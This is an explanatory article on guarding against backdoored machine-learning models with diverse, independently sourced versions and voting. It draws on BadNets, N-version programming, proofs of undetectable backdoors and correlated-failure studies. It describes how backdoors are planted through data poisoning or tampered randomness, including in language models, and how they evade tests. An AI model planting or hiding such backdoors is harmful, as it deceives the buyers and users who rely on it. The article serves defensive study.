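# Using independently sourced models to guard against undetectable backdoors

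## What does it mean to guard against backdoors with models from different suppliers?

A backdoor is hidden behaviour that a supplier or an intruder plants in a machine-learning model and that appears only when the input contains a trigger, such as a phrase, a pattern of pixels or an object in the camera's view. Companies that buy models, or pay someone else to train them, seldom see the training, and a dishonest supplier can deliver a backdoored model that otherwise works well. One defence is to get several models for the same task from different suppliers, run them all on every input, and act only on an output that enough of them share. Each model is called a version, and the component that compares their outputs and decides what the system does is called the voter. The general name for this arrangement is diverse redundancy. Engineers were using voting against worn-out hardware by the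 early 1960s and against programming mistakes by the late 1970s. Its use against sabotage is newer and rests on different assumptions.

### A sticker on a stop sign

The standard example comes from *BadNets* by Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017). They started with a model that finds traffic signs in pictures from a car-mounted camera and sorts them into stop signs, speed limits and warning signs. Its training set held 8,612 images of American roads. To plant the backdoor, they copied some of the stop-sign pictures, pasted a yellow square about the size of a Post-it note onto the sign in each copy, labelled the copies as speed limits, and trained the model on the originals and copies together. Altering some of a model's training data to plant a behaviour is called data poisoning.

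The resulting model classified 90.3% of stop signs with the yellow square as speed-limit signs. This is the attack success rate, the share of triggered inputs that produce the attacker's intended output. The researchers then stuck a real Post-it on a stop sign near their office and photographed it, and the model labelled it a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

Ordinary accuracy tests miss the backdoor. A buyer normally tests a delivered model on a private set of held-out images and accepts it if its score clears some threshold. Those images show ordinary signs without the yellow square, so the backdoor stays dormant. On clean images, the backdoored model averaged 89.3%, against 90.0% for an honestly trained one, and a variant triggered by a flower sticker scored 90.2%. A suspicious buyer might have noticed that the yellow-square model's accuracy on speed limits was 82.9%, down from 88.3%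 for the honest model, but its accuracy on warning signs was higher, and neither difference would have pointed the buyer to a sticker. To catch the backdoor by testing, the buyer would have to try the right sticker, and the attacker can choose from an unlimited number. For some backdoors, cryptographers have proved, under stated assumptions, that no efficient test can tell the backdoored model from a clean one.

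A backdoor can also come from someone other than the supplier. *Backdoor Attacks and Countermeasures on Deep Learning*, a survey by Gao, Doan and colleagues (2020), lists six points at which an attacker can insert one, including the software libraries used for training, a pretrained model the developer builds on, and data from unvetted sources. An honest supplier who collects poisoned pictures delivers a backdoored model without knowing it.

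Redundancy removes the need to find the backdoor. The buyer does not have to know which model is compromised or what triggers the backdoor, as long as the other models do not misbehave in the same way on the same input.

### From voting circuits to voting models

Triple modular redundancy is the simplest form of the idea. Lyons and Vanderkulk (1962), in *The Use of Triple-Modular Redundancy to Improve Computer Reliability*, described it for computers in space and military systems, where repair during operation is impractical. Three identical modules do the same computation, and a voting circuit passes on whatever at least two of them output. They credited the original concept to John von Neumann. If each module works with probability $R_M$, and the modules fail independently of one another, the system works when all three modules work or exactly two do:

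$$R = R_M^3 + 3R_M^2(1-R_M) = 3R_M^2 - 2R_M^3$$

With a majority vote, three modules that are each 90% reliable make a system that is 97.2% reliable, and modules that are 99% reliable make one that is 99.97% reliable. If each module is less than 50% reliable, voting makes the system less reliable than a single module. These figures assume a perfect voter. Lyons and Vanderkulk also triplicated the voting circuits, since the failure of a single one could bring down everything that depended on it.

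Identical copies protect against a component that burns out. They do nothing about a mistake in the design, because every copy contains it. In software all faults are design faults, as Avizienis (1990), in *Software Fault Tolerance*, pointed out, so copying a program copies its bugs. His answer, which he and Liming Chen published in 1977 after two years of work at UCLA, was N-version programming. Two or more teams write functionally equivalent programs from the same specification without contact with one another, where practical in different languages and with different algorithms and tools. The programs run side by side, and a decision algorithm compares their results at set checkpoints and looks for a consensus. (The thought is older than electronics. Avizienis quotes Dionysius Lardner, who in 1834 recommended checking a calculation by giving it to separate computers, preferably working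 by different methods.)

Comparing the outputs of two programs can show only that they disagree, and the system then has to shut down safely or recover by some other means. Choosing between the two outputs requires a third program to break the tie.

The method consists mostly of keeping the teams apart. Avizienis worried about "fault leaks", channels through which one mistake can reach several versions, such as a casual conversation, a flawed manual, or a faulty compiler that two teams both use. His rules banned direct communication between teams and sent every question in writing through a coordinating group, which kept the messages so that it could trace leaks later. But all the teams worked from the same specification, and an ambiguity in it could lead them to make related errors. Chen and Avizienis called the claim that separate effort greatly reduces identical faults a "conjecture",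 and later experiments challenged it.

Machida (2019), in *On the Diversity of Machine Learning Models for System Reliability*, applied the idea to machine learning. Because a model is learned from data rather than written from a specification, the training set becomes one of the main ways versions can differ. They can also differ in learning algorithm, architecture (the layout of the neural network) and training settings. *N-version Machine Learning System*, a summary by the University of Tsukuba's Laboratory for System Dependability, adds program code and software libraries. Machida trained three kinds of model on handwritten digits and found that at least one of the three was right on 99.34% of the test images, against 98.91% for the best model alone. A majority vote could not always achieve that gain, because two weaker models that make the same mistake outvote a better one that is right.

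All of this work deals with accidental failures, whereas a backdoor is deliberate. The reliability $R_M$ is an average over the inputs that happen to turn up, but an attacker chooses the input. A compromised sign classifier may be 89% accurate on the road in general and still fail nine times in ten on a stop sign bearing the attacker's sticker. Protection against such an attack depends on how many versions respond to the same sticker.

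### Three suppliers and a voter

Suppose a carmaker buys sign classifiers from suppliers A, B and C. Each supplier collected its own pictures, chose its own architecture and wrote its own training code. The voter accepts any reading that at least two of the three classifiers share. Otherwise it abstains by giving no reading, and the car responds cautiously, perhaps by slowing down. Abstention is possible because three sign classifiers can return three different answers, whereas a circuit voting on three binary outputs always has a majority. The table leaves out ordinary mistakes and includes, for comparison, a stricter voter that requires all three classifiers to agree.

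| Stop sign and state of the versions | A | B | C | Two-of-three voter | Unanimous voter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No sticker, any versions compromised | stop | stop | stop | stop | stop |
| Yellow square, A compromised | speed limit | stop | stop | stop | abstains |
| Yellow square, A and B compromised with that trigger and target | speed limit | speed limit | stop | speed limit | abstains |
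| Yellow square, A compromised with that trigger, B with a flower | speed limit | stop | stop | stop | abstains |

If one version is compromised, the two-of-three voter still gives the right answer and the car stops. If two are compromised and share a trigger and a target, the voter gives the attacker's answer. Both cases produce a two-to-one split, which doesn't show which side is compromised. Requiring unanimity blocks the false reading in both cases, but it also makes the voter abstain on every ordinary disagreement, and an attacker who controls a single version can force an abstention at will with a sticker.

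Ordinary mistakes weaken this protection. The model without a backdoor in *BadNets* recognised 89.7% of clean stop signs, so it got about one in ten wrong. If A is compromised and the sticker is on the sign, a single such mistake by B or C removes the majority for "stop". If the mistaken reading is "speed limit", the attacker wins after compromising only one version.

*Reliability Characterization for N-version Object Detection* (Nagao and Machida, 2026) states that under any voting strategy, a system's reliability cannot exceed the share of cases in which at least one version is right. The paper stud​ies accidental errors in a driving simulator, but the same limit applies to a trigger that works on every version, because no voting rule can pick the right answer when every version is wrong.

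### The case for voting against backdoors

Gao and colleagues proposed the defence in a short passage on future directions at the end of their survey. A customer who outsources training would give the job to parties that do not collude, such as Microsoft and Google. A customer who starts from pretrained models would pick them at random from different sources. The system would then accept a decision only when all or a majority of the models agree. They compared this with in-house development, in which the company that builds the system collects the data and trains the model itself under secure conditions. In-house development would remove most openings for an attacker, but they judged majority voting more practical.

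Their argument has two premises. The first is that backdoors do not transfer between models. They contrast backdoors with adversarial examples, which are inputs that an attacker alters slightly so that an honestly trained model gets them wrong. An adversarial example made for one model often works on others trained for the same task, even those with a different architecture, so three honestly trained versions can all misclassify the same altered picture. A backdoor exists only in a model that someone has tampered with. A yellow square has no effect on a classifier whose training never tied it to speed limits, so an attacker who wants two votes has to tamper with two versions.

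The other premise is that separate attackers are unlikely to pick the same trigger. Even if both suppliers return backdoored models, Gao and colleagues doubt that the triggers will match, which is the situation in the last row of the table. They don't mention that the targets would have to match as well. If the same sticker makes one compromised version output "speed limit" and another output "warning", the three versions split three ways and the voter abstains. But someone who learns both triggers can activate both backdoors by putting both stickers on the same sign. The defense therefore depends on the attackers choosing different triggers and keeping them secret from each other and from third parties.

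A related defence also relies heavily on providers not colluding. In *Backdoor Detection through Replicated Execution of Outsourced Training* (2025), the customer outsources the same training job several times and measures the distances between the returned models, rather than comparing their outputs as a voter would. With fifteen providers who do not collude, the method detects backdoors with high accuracy even if only 40% are honest. When one dishonest provider returns five of the fifteen models, those five resemble one another and form a cluster, just as the honest models do. The method then works only because the honest models are in the majority.

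Gao and colleagues gave reasons for both premises but did not measure either. The protection depends on whether backdoors stay within the model that someone tampered with and whether real attackers would diverge, and both are empirical questions.

### Why an ensemble from one team is not enough

Machine learning teams routinely combine several models into an ensemble, and most ensembles come from a single team. Some standard methods train every model on random samples from one dataset, while others vary the architecture. In *Robust and Safe Traffic Sign Recognition using N-version with Weighted Voting*, Gao, Wen and Machida (2025) trained three well-known image networks, AlexNet, VGG16 and EfficientNetB0, on the same set of German traffic signs. A simple majority vote classified 97.88% of clean test images correctly, slightly below the 98.13% of the best single network, while a vote that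 also took account of each network's confidence and safety record reached 98.40%. This design offers some protection against ordinary mistakes, but it leaves a gap against backdoors, because anyone who had slipped stickered stop signs into the shared training set could have compromised all three networks.

The weights are also a problem because they let one network decide every disagreement when the system counts weighted labels. EfficientNetB0, which had the best safety score, received a weight of 0.573, more than the other two together. This weighting may be a sensible way to reduce accidents, but it means a saboteur needs to target only that network.

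Building diverse models within one team is popular because it takes little extra work. In *N-Version Programming for ML Components*, Gujarati, Gopalakrishnan and Pattabiraman (2020) observed that an extra version of a trained model takes more computation but no extra programming, and they considered systems with dozens or hundreds of versions. Their mathematical model divides each version into a part that varies and a part that all versions share, and a fault in the shared part can make the versions fail together. In a one-team ensemble, the shared part includes the data, training scripts, computers and staff. An employee with access to the training pipeline could plant the same backdoor in every member. Gao and colleagues' argument about mismatched triggers would not apply, because no second attacker would be choosing a different trigger.

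Buying from separate suppliers is meant to shrink that common part. It costs more, since each supplier has to gather data and build a model from scratch, and it does not guarantee that the models are independent. Two suppliers who never communicate may still have downloaded the same public pictures. They would then have a common-mode exposure, a single cause that can compromise several models at once.

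## What makes a backdoor undetectable, and how can one be planted?

The yellow-square backdoor escaped an accuracy test, but a better test might have caught it. Researchers have built tools that search a model for suspiciously effective triggers or look for traces of poisoned data in its internal activity, and attackers have responded with backdoors that evade those tools. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that some backdoors evade every efficient test, including tests that nobody has invented yet.

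### What a tester would have to do

In their example, a bank pays an outside company to train a model for approving loans. The company dishonestly keeps a secret key, which lets it get whichever decision it wants on any application by altering the application very slightly, perhaps in the last digits of the requested amount. It could sell this service to applicants. This trigger is more flexible than a sticker because the key holder can compute a suitable small change for any input.

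To define undetectability, imagine a game. A referee tosses a coin and gives the tester either a model from an honest training procedure or a model from the dishonest one. The tester examines it and answers "backdoored" or "clean". The two kinds of model are computationally indistinguishable if every efficient tester $A$ answers "backdoored" (written as 1) almost equally often in both cases:

$$\left|\Pr[A(\text{honest model})=1]-\Pr[A(\text{backdoored model})=1]\right|\le \text{negl}(n)$$

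Here $n$ measures the size of the problem. A tester is "efficient" if its running time grows no faster than some polynomial in $n$, and $\text{negl}(n)$ is a quantity that shrinks faster than one over any polynomial. In practice, an efficient test that wrongly flags 5% of honest models will also flag about 5% of backdoored ones. Lowering the threshold for flagging a model raises both rates together.

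Measuring accuracy is an efficient test, so an undetectably backdoored model must be about as accurate as an honestly trained one, and triggered inputs must almost never appear in ordinary data.

Undetectability also depends on how much the tester may see. Under black-box undetectability, the tester can only send the model inputs and read its outputs. White-box undetectability is stronger because the tester receives a complete description of the model, including every weight, and still cannot do better than guess.

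### Signatures and tampered random numbers

The black-box result applies to every kind of classifier. Its only assumption is the minimal one in cryptography, that there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse.

The idea comes from digital signatures. A person signs a document with a private key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key, but checking signatures doesn't help anyone forge them. The inputs that trigger the backdoor are like validly signed documents, in that the backdoored model responds to them and only the holder of the private key can produce them. A tester who sends the model millions of queries is like a forger trying to guess a signature.

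Someone who reads the weights may notice the part of the model that does the checking, so this backdoor has no white-box guarantee. Even that reader cannot find an input on which the backdoored model differs from the original. Goldwasser and colleagues also proved that the backdoor is non-replicable, meaning an onlooker who collects triggered inputs cannot use them to make new ones. This makes it harder for a third party to combine two suppliers' triggers against a voting system.

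The white-box result applies to a much narrower class, models that learn from random features. Such a model passes the input through many randomly drawn functions, and training adjusts only how much each function counts towards the decision. In Random Fourier Features, the functions are cosine waves. The dishonest supplier runs the agreed algorithm on the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers, hiding a pattern in them. A tester could tell them from ordinary random numbers only by solving a problem called Continuous Learning With Errors, which is at least as hard as certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions). Cryptographers use those lattice problems as the basis for encryption designed to withstand quantum computers.

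A customer could receive a backdoored model even with a mathematical proof that the supplier ran exactly the prescribed computation on the prescribed data, unless the proof also covered the source of the randomness.

Goldwasser and colleagues give a similar construction for networks with one hidden layer of random ReLU units, a simple and common type of artificial neuron. It relies on the difficulty of sparse principal component analysis (sparse PCA), the task of detecting that data vary slightly more than expected along a hidden direction involving only a few coordinates.

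| Backdoor | What the tester may see | Assumption | Models covered | Can an onlooker reuse a trigger? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signature-based | Outputs only | One-way functions exist | Any classifier | No |
| Random Fourier Features | Weights and training data | Worst-case lattice problems are hard | One-layer cosine networks with random features | Yes |
| Random ReLU | Weights and training data | Sparse PCA is hard | One-layer ReLU networks with random features | Yes |

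Random-feature models differ greatly from the networks that companies sell today, and several papers from 2026 try to close the gap. Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026), in *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, prove white-box undetectability for pretrained image classifiers if sparse PCA is hard, although the clean model in their comparison is a copy with random noise added to some of its weights. Eggen, Reiestad and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space*, object that training would not naturally produce such a noisy copy. They present a backdoor for two widely used image architectures and conjecture, but do not prove, that it is undetectable. Unlike the 2022 constructions, the backdoors in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) stay hidden even from a tester with unlimited computing power. Collins, Cumberland and colleagues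 (2026), in *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features*, built small working examples with ordinary numerical software and could not distinguish them from clean models with statistical tests, though such tests cannot establish that the underlying problem is hard.

The dispute over the right clean model matters most to buyers who receive the weights. A buyer who can only send queries to a supplier's server is in the black-box setting, where the 2022 result applies to any classifier.

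### When installing a trigger means teaching it

All of these backdoors require control over the training process or the finished model, but many attackers can only poison data that someone else will train on. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proved that an attacker who works only through the labels of poisoned data cannot get the kind of secrecy a digital signature provides.

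The theorem is about the trigger rule, the condition that separates triggered inputs from all others. For the sign classifier, the rule was whether the sign had a yellow square on it. For a language model, it might be a grammatical pattern or a style of writing. An attacker with a rule like that can keep composing new triggers, so blocking the known ones achieves little, and a defender needs to recover the rule itself. The attacker wants a rule that is easy to use and impossible for anyone else to reconstruct.

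Suppose the rule $V$ gives 1 for a triggered input and 0 for any other. The attacker collects a sample $S$ of inputs and labels each one using $V$. For a language model, this means pairing triggered inputs with the malicious response and the rest with normal responses. The rest of the training setup, including the architecture, the starting weights and the random numbers, does not depend on $V$.

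If the attack works, the trained model misbehaves on fresh triggered inputs and behaves normally on others. Anyone can now use it to apply the rule: give it an input $x$ and see whether it misbehaves. Call the resulting yes-or-no answer $h_S(x)$. If the model misses a share $\varepsilon_1$ of triggered inputs and misfires on a share $\varepsilon_0$ of the rest, then

$$\Pr[h_S(x)\ne V(x)]\le \varepsilon_1\Pr[V(x)=1]+\varepsilon_0\Pr[V(x)=0]\le\max(\varepsilon_0,\varepsilon_1)$$

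A model that misses 5% of triggers and misfires on 2% of other inputs is thus a classifier for the rule with an error of at most 5%. The training run has turned labelled examples into a classifier that works on new cases, which is what it means to learn a rule. A defender with equally many labelled examples from the same source can repeat the run and recover the rule just as accurately. (Kaneko assumes that the defender knows the training procedure and only the rule is secret, a standard convention in cryptography.)

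An attacker cannot use poisoned labels to install a rule that is too hard for any efficient algorithm to learn from examples, because a successful installation would itself be an efficient way of learning the rule. A secret key doesn't help, because a defender who can inspect the whole system can see a key in the model's instructions, and a key could have got into the weights only through the labels.

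Kaneko tested the argument on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, training one copy of each as the attacker's model and another as the defender's. The inputs were lists of sixteen numbers below 1,024. Under the easy rule, a list was a trigger if the number in one secret position was at least 512. With 10,000 triggers in the training data, the attackers' models applied this rule to new lists with 86% to 94% accuracy, and the defenders' models reconstructed it with 85% to 93% accuracy. The hard rule used a secret weighted sum of all sixteen numbers, and both the attackers' and defenders' models scored about 50%, no better than guessing. The attackers' models had largely memorised their training examples, on which they scored 82% to 87%. Sixteen numbers are too few for real cryptographic strength, so the hard-rule result shows a limit of the usual training method, not of every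 possible algorithm.

Three published attacks, based on sentence structure, writing style and word statistics, gave similar results. The attackers' average accuracies were 86%, 79% and 90%, and the defenders' were 84%, 80% and 88%. These attacks were built to evade particular detectors, but that did not protect them once the defender had examples to learn from.

Getting the examples is the hard part. The theorem assumes the defender has inputs correctly labelled as triggers or non-triggers, but a buyer inspecting a new sign classifier has no labelled photographs of stickered signs. Labelled examples might come from an investigation after an attack, or from attempts to provoke bad behaviour. Kaneko also tried labels that a defender could obtain from the model itself, using an existing tool that searches for likely triggers. For rules that required one or two particular strings in the text,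 the defender needed no more examples than with perfect labels. For rules that required ten strings, most runs failed to get the error down to 5% even with 10,000 examples.

Kaneko's result therefore concerns reconstruction, and does not guarantee that a defender will notice a backdoor, find a first trigger or remove the behaviour. A backdoor whose rule is trivial to learn can still do damage if nobody is looking for it. The theorem also does not cover attackers who edit the weights directly, tamper with the randomness of training, or optimise the poisoned inputs against the secret rule. The constructions of Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues modify the model or its randomness, so the two sets of results do not conflict.

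A dishonest supplier can plant a backdoor in ways that allow cryptographic hiding, so the buyer may never be able to find it or work out its trigger. An outsider who only poisons labels cannot gain the same advantage over a defender with good examples. However, that outsider may reach several suppliers at once through a public dataset, while a dishonest supplier directly controls only its own version of the model.

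### Protection that does not depend on detection

People wash their hands without first checking for germs. The analogy, which Goldwasser and her co-authors credit to the cryptographer Or Zamir, also applies to voting, which can defeat a backdoor without detecting it. The proofs of undetectability concern a tester who lacks the key and so cannot find an input that triggers the backdoor. During an attack, the attacker supplies such an input. If the other models do not respond to it, they can outvote the backdoored one, even if the backdoor meets every technical definition of undetectability.

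Other remedies that do not rely on detecting the backdoor can also fail. Training the delivered model a little further may not remove the backdoor. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues showed that a supplier can convert any neural network into one of similar size that computes the same outputs and does not change under further training by gradient descent, the standard method. They also analysed a defence that averages the model's answers over many slightly noisy copies of the input. This neutralises triggers that are small compared with the noise, but an attacker who knows the noise level can prepare a larger trigger.

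Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, developed a way to clean a single untrusted model without a second supplier. It builds on a 1980s technique for correcting a faulty program without finding out which inputs it gets wrong. For example, a program might add numbers modulo $n$ (wrapping round at $n$, as a clock does at twelve) but give a wrong answer on a random 15% of inputs. To compute $x+y$, we pick a random number $u$, use the program to compute $x+u$ and $y-u$, and then use it again to add the two results, which cancels $u$. All three calls are right about 61% of the time, since $0.85^3\approx0.61$, so repeating the procedure with fresh random numbers and taking the majority answer makes an error very unlikely.

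An attacker who plants a backdoor chooses where the model makes errors, so the errors are not random. The defender therefore replaces the suspicious input with several queries that are each distributed like an ordinary input. An accurate model answers nearly all ordinary inputs correctly, wherever the attacker has placed the errors. Averaging the model's answers over noisy copies of the input lacks this protection because the copies all stay close to the original, in a region the attacker may have corrupted entirely.

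The defender needs a way to work back from those answers to the one they want, and this is where the method becomes restrictive. The paper covers only tasks whose correct answers come close to one of these types of function:

- **Linear functions.** The answer is a weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant. The defender queries two random points that lie on a straight line with the input of interest, extends the line to that input, and takes the median over many repetitions. This magnifies small errors. With 100 input variables, the basic guarantee keeps the final answer within 1 unit only if the supplied model is within 0.0005 of the truth on nearly all inputs, and the attacker can still steer the answer inside that margin.
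- **Polynomials.** For a polynomial of degree $d$, the defender queries $d+1$ points on a line and fits a curve through them. With $n$ variables the error can grow by a factor on the order of $(nd^2)^d$, which for 100 variables and degree 2 is already 160,000 before any constants.
- **Fourier-heavy functions.** These take yes-or-no inputs and combine a limited number of parities, each of which records whether an odd or even number of certain inputs are "yes". Every parity that matters must carry at least some minimum weight $\tau$. Shallow decision trees belong here, as do functions that depend on only a few of their inputs.

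For Fourier-heavy functions, the defender obtains a whole clean model instead of correcting one answer at a time. The defender queries the supplied model to find which parities matter, then estimates their weights from fresh data. Any sufficiently accurate model gives the same list of parities, whether or not it has a backdoor. However, the accuracy requirement is strict. For a decision tree of depth at most two, $\tau$ is one half, and the theorem requires the supplied model to be wrong on no more than $(\tau/12)^2$ of inputs, or about 0.17%. The honest sign classifier in the stop-sign experiment was wrong on about 10%.

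All three methods are designed so that the cleaned result should be essentially the same whichever accurate model the supplier delivered, which prevents the supplier from influencing it. The buyer can easily check the model's accuracy on a random sample. The structure of the task is harder to verify. The buyer generally has to assume it, and also assume that inputs are spread evenly over their range, but neither assumption requires trusting the supplier.

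Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues also showed that no such method can work for every task. When the correct answers follow no pattern, the defender learns no more from querying the supplied model than from a similar number of ordinary labelled examples, and might as well train a new model. The researchers left open whether such methods would work for broader families of functions that are common in real data. Nobody has shown that recognising road signs or writing text belongs to a family for which they would work. Voting needs no special structure in the task, but it needs other versions that answer correctly on the input the attacker chose.

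## Do separately built versions fail separately?

If one of the three suppliers is dishonest, the car reads a stickered stop sign correctly only if the other two classifiers both do. The formula for triple modular redundancy assumes that modules fail independently, which is reasonable for components that wear out at random. Engineers first tested whether separately designed versions of ordinary computer programs also fail independently.

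### Twenty-seven programs and a million tests

By the mid-1980s, some working systems already relied on the assumption that separately written programs fail independently. Two such programs controlled the slats and flaps of the Airbus A310, and a disagreement between them disconnected the system. Another pair controlled railway signals around Gothenburg, which turned red if the programs disagreed. Neither arrangement catches a mistake that both programs make at once. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) describes both systems and reports the first large experiment designed to test the assumption.

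Knight and Leveson gave one specification to students in advanced computer science classes at the University of Virginia and the University of California at Irvine, who wrote 27 programs without discussing the work with one another. Each program had to decide from simulated radar echoes whether to launch an interceptor at an object. The decision depended on fifteen conditions, many of them geometric, such as whether a group of points fits inside a circle of a given radius. A program entered the experiment once it had passed 200 random tests. Each program got a different set of tests, because a common set would have filtered the same faults out of all of them. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million random inputs. They counted a failure whenever a program crashed or any of its 241 results differed from those of a reference program, which had already been run on several million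 tests.

Six of the programs never failed, and the worst was right on 99% of the inputs. If programs with these failure rates had failed independently, two or more would have been expected to fail together on about 126 of the million inputs. They did so on 1,255. Three programs failed together on 343 of those inputs, and eight did on two of them.

One Virginia program failed on 323 inputs, and one Irvine program failed on all of them. The Irvine program failed on only 936 inputs in all, so if the two had failed independently, we would expect less than one joint failure. Every common fault the researchers had examined by then involved programs from both universities, so shared teaching is an unlikely explanation.

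Some of the faults were easy to make. Four programmers compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which is equivalent on paper but not on a machine that rounds its numbers. The programs also had to check whether three points lie on a straight line. They do if the angle at one of the points is 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one programmer forgot the 180-degree case. One of these programs failed 231 times and another 37 times, and the first failed whenever the second did. Roughly half of the 45 faults involved two or more programs. Knight and Leveson did not blame the specification, which had been debugged in an earlier experiment. They suggested, among other things, that some parts of a problem are simply harder than others. When they asked the students which parts had given them trouble, the answers were surprisingly similar.

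The experiment covered a single small problem, and most of the programmers had less than a year's experience outside their degrees, though the most experienced real-time programmer among them also wrote a program with several of the common faults. Knight and Leveson concluded only that the reliability of N-version programming may fall short of what the independence formula predicts, and they advised against using the method in life-critical systems until more evidence was available. Some of its proponents objected strongly, and in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused them of misdescribing the work.

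### Why hard inputs make versions fail together

Programs can fail together even if their authors never communicate. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, showed why. Consider all the programs that programmers might write for a task, and let $\theta(x)$ be the share of them that fail on input $x$. Pick two at random. On that one input each fails with probability $\theta(x)$, and because the two picks are separate, both fail with probability $\theta(x)^2$. The overall rate of joint failure is the average of $\theta(x)^2$ over the inputs that turn up in use:

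$$P(\text{both fail}) = E[\theta^2] = (E[\theta])^2 + \mathrm{Var}(\theta)$$

The first term is the rate at which both versions would fail if their failures were independent. The second is the variance of $\theta$, which measures how much difficulty varies from input to input. If one version fails, the input is probably a hard one, so the other version is more likely to fail as well. Because a variance cannot be negative, versions drawn from the same population fail together, averaged over many draws, at least as often as they would if their failures were independent. The two rates are equal only if every input is equally hard. A particular pair may still fail on entirely different inputs.

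Suppose that 2% of inputs each cause half of all versions to fail, and the rest cause no failures. A single version then fails 1% of the time. If failures were independent, two versions would fail together on $0.01^2 = 0.0001$ of inputs, but the true rate is $0.02 \times 0.5^2 = 0.005$, fifty times as high. The table compares this case with others in which a single version also fails 1% of the time.

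| How difficulty is distributed | One version fails | Two versions both fail | At least two of three fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every input defeats 1% of versions | 1% | 0.01% | 0.03% |
| 10% of inputs defeat a tenth of versions | 1% | 0.1% | 0.28% |
| 2% of inputs defeat half of versions | 1% | 0.5% | 1% |
| 1.25% of inputs defeat four fifths of versions | 1% | 0.8% | 1.12% |

In the third row, a majority vote among three versions is no better than a single version. In the last row the vote is worse, because most versions are wrong on the hard inputs and outvote the few that are right. Adding more versions would raise the failure rate further, towards 1.25%.

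Eckhardt and Lee thought a milder pattern was more realistic. They had almost no data, so they made up a distribution in which no input makes more than a tenth of versions fail and the average failure rate is 2 in 10,000. With this distribution, voting among five versions cuts failures about a hundredfold, but it would cut them more than a hundred-thousandfold if the versions failed independently. Getting below one failure in a billion takes seventeen versions, rather than the five that would be enough under independence.

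Their model counts the system as failed whenever a majority of versions fail, even if the wrong answers differ. That is too pessimistic for the carmaker. Its voter abstains when the classifiers give three different answers, so the danger is that two versions make the same mistake.

The model also assumes that every version comes from the same population. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, considered versions that different methods produce. Each method then has its own pattern of hard inputs, $\theta_A$ and $\theta_B$, and the joint rate becomes

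$$P(\text{both fail}) = E[\theta_A]\,E[\theta_B] + \mathrm{Cov}(\theta_A,\theta_B)$$

A covariance, unlike a variance, can be negative, so versions built by different methods can fail together less often than they would if their failures were independent. For example, if half of the classifiers built one way fail in fog, half of those built another way fail in low sun, and neither kind fails otherwise, a pair with one of each never fails together, provided that fog and low sun never coincide. Littlewood and Miller showed that deliberately using different methods lowers the chance of joint failure in their model. For two-out-of-three voting, though, they found no simple rule for choosing the methods without relying on conditions that nobody can check in practice.

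Diversity therefore helps a buyer when different inputs are hard for different models. Two companies that use the same methods on similar data may not provide this diversity, even if they have never had any contact.

### The experiment repeated with AI programmers

N-version programming stayed rare partly because it meant paying several teams to write the same program. Coding agents, AI systems that write and test software on their own, have made extra versions cheap. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) gave the original interceptor specification to five agent systems running 23 models between them. They asked each model for one version each in Python, Rust and Pascal. Of the 69 attempts, 48 passed the 200 acceptance tests and were then run on a million random inputs.

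Of the 48 programs, 27 never failed. The others failed together much more often than chance would explain, with at least two programs failing on each of 429 inputs, compared with the 115.36 inputs expected if failures were independent. Using different programming languages did little to prevent shared failures. Of the 146 pairs of failing programs written in different languages, 81 pairs failed on exactly the same inputs.

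One mistake caused most of this. Two of the fifteen conditions ask whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius. Many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three points. When the points form a long, flat triangle, a much smaller circle can cover them, so these programs reported that the points did not fit when they did. Agents from different companies made the same error.

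Voting still helped. When the researchers took the majority result in each of the 17,296 possible groups of three, mean failures per million inputs fell from 387.44 for single programs to 130.99 for groups, and 68% of the groups never failed. These averages make voting look somewhat better than it was, because one program failed 10,469 times, more than the other 47 combined, and its two partners could usually outvote it. Without that program, single versions averaged about 173 failures. The groups that failed at all averaged about 416 failures, close to the maximum of 419, as one would expect if two members shared a mistake, which voting cannot correct.

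Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, measured the loss on a wider range of tasks. They had twelve language models solve 224 programming-contest problems in five languages, and kept the programs that passed three basic tests. For each group of programs, they calculated how much a majority vote would have improved reliability if failures were independent, and what share of that improvement the vote achieved. The share was 0.43 for groups of three and 0.44 for groups of five. When every program in the group came from the same model, it dropped to 0.27 and 0.24. The share of problems solved without any error rose from 0.88 for an average single program to 0.90 with three versions and 0.91 with five.

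Using different models made the most difference to how much voting helped, followed by using different programming languages. Changing the prompt, even to ask for an unconventional solution, made hardly any difference. On ordinary inputs, about 66% of program pairs failed together significantly more often than chance predicts. On edge cases such as the largest permitted input, where reliability matters most, about 72% did.

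Nogueira and colleagues also read some of the faulty programs, and found that counting joint failures can understate how much versions have in common. On one problem, 34 partly correct programs failed in 16 different patterns, but most of the programs used the same flawed idea, which failed on different inputs depending on the details of the code. The study did not include the largest models available, so its absolute figures will soon be out of date.

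### When the versions are models

The versions in those experiments were programs, but the carmaker's are trained models. The most extensive measurements of shared errors between models come from language models answering questions.

Multiple-choice questions let researchers check whether two models that are both wrong pick the same wrong answer, the kind of error that defeats a two-of-three voter. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on 14,042 questions with four options each. When both models in a pair were wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, against 33% expected by chance. In a second collection, with 349 models and mostly ten-option questions, the figure was 42% against 13%. Models from the same company or with the same architecture had more errors in common. More accurate models also had more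 errors in common, even after the researchers controlled for company and architecture, which is a problem for a buyer who wants to assemble a panel of the best models from different suppliers.

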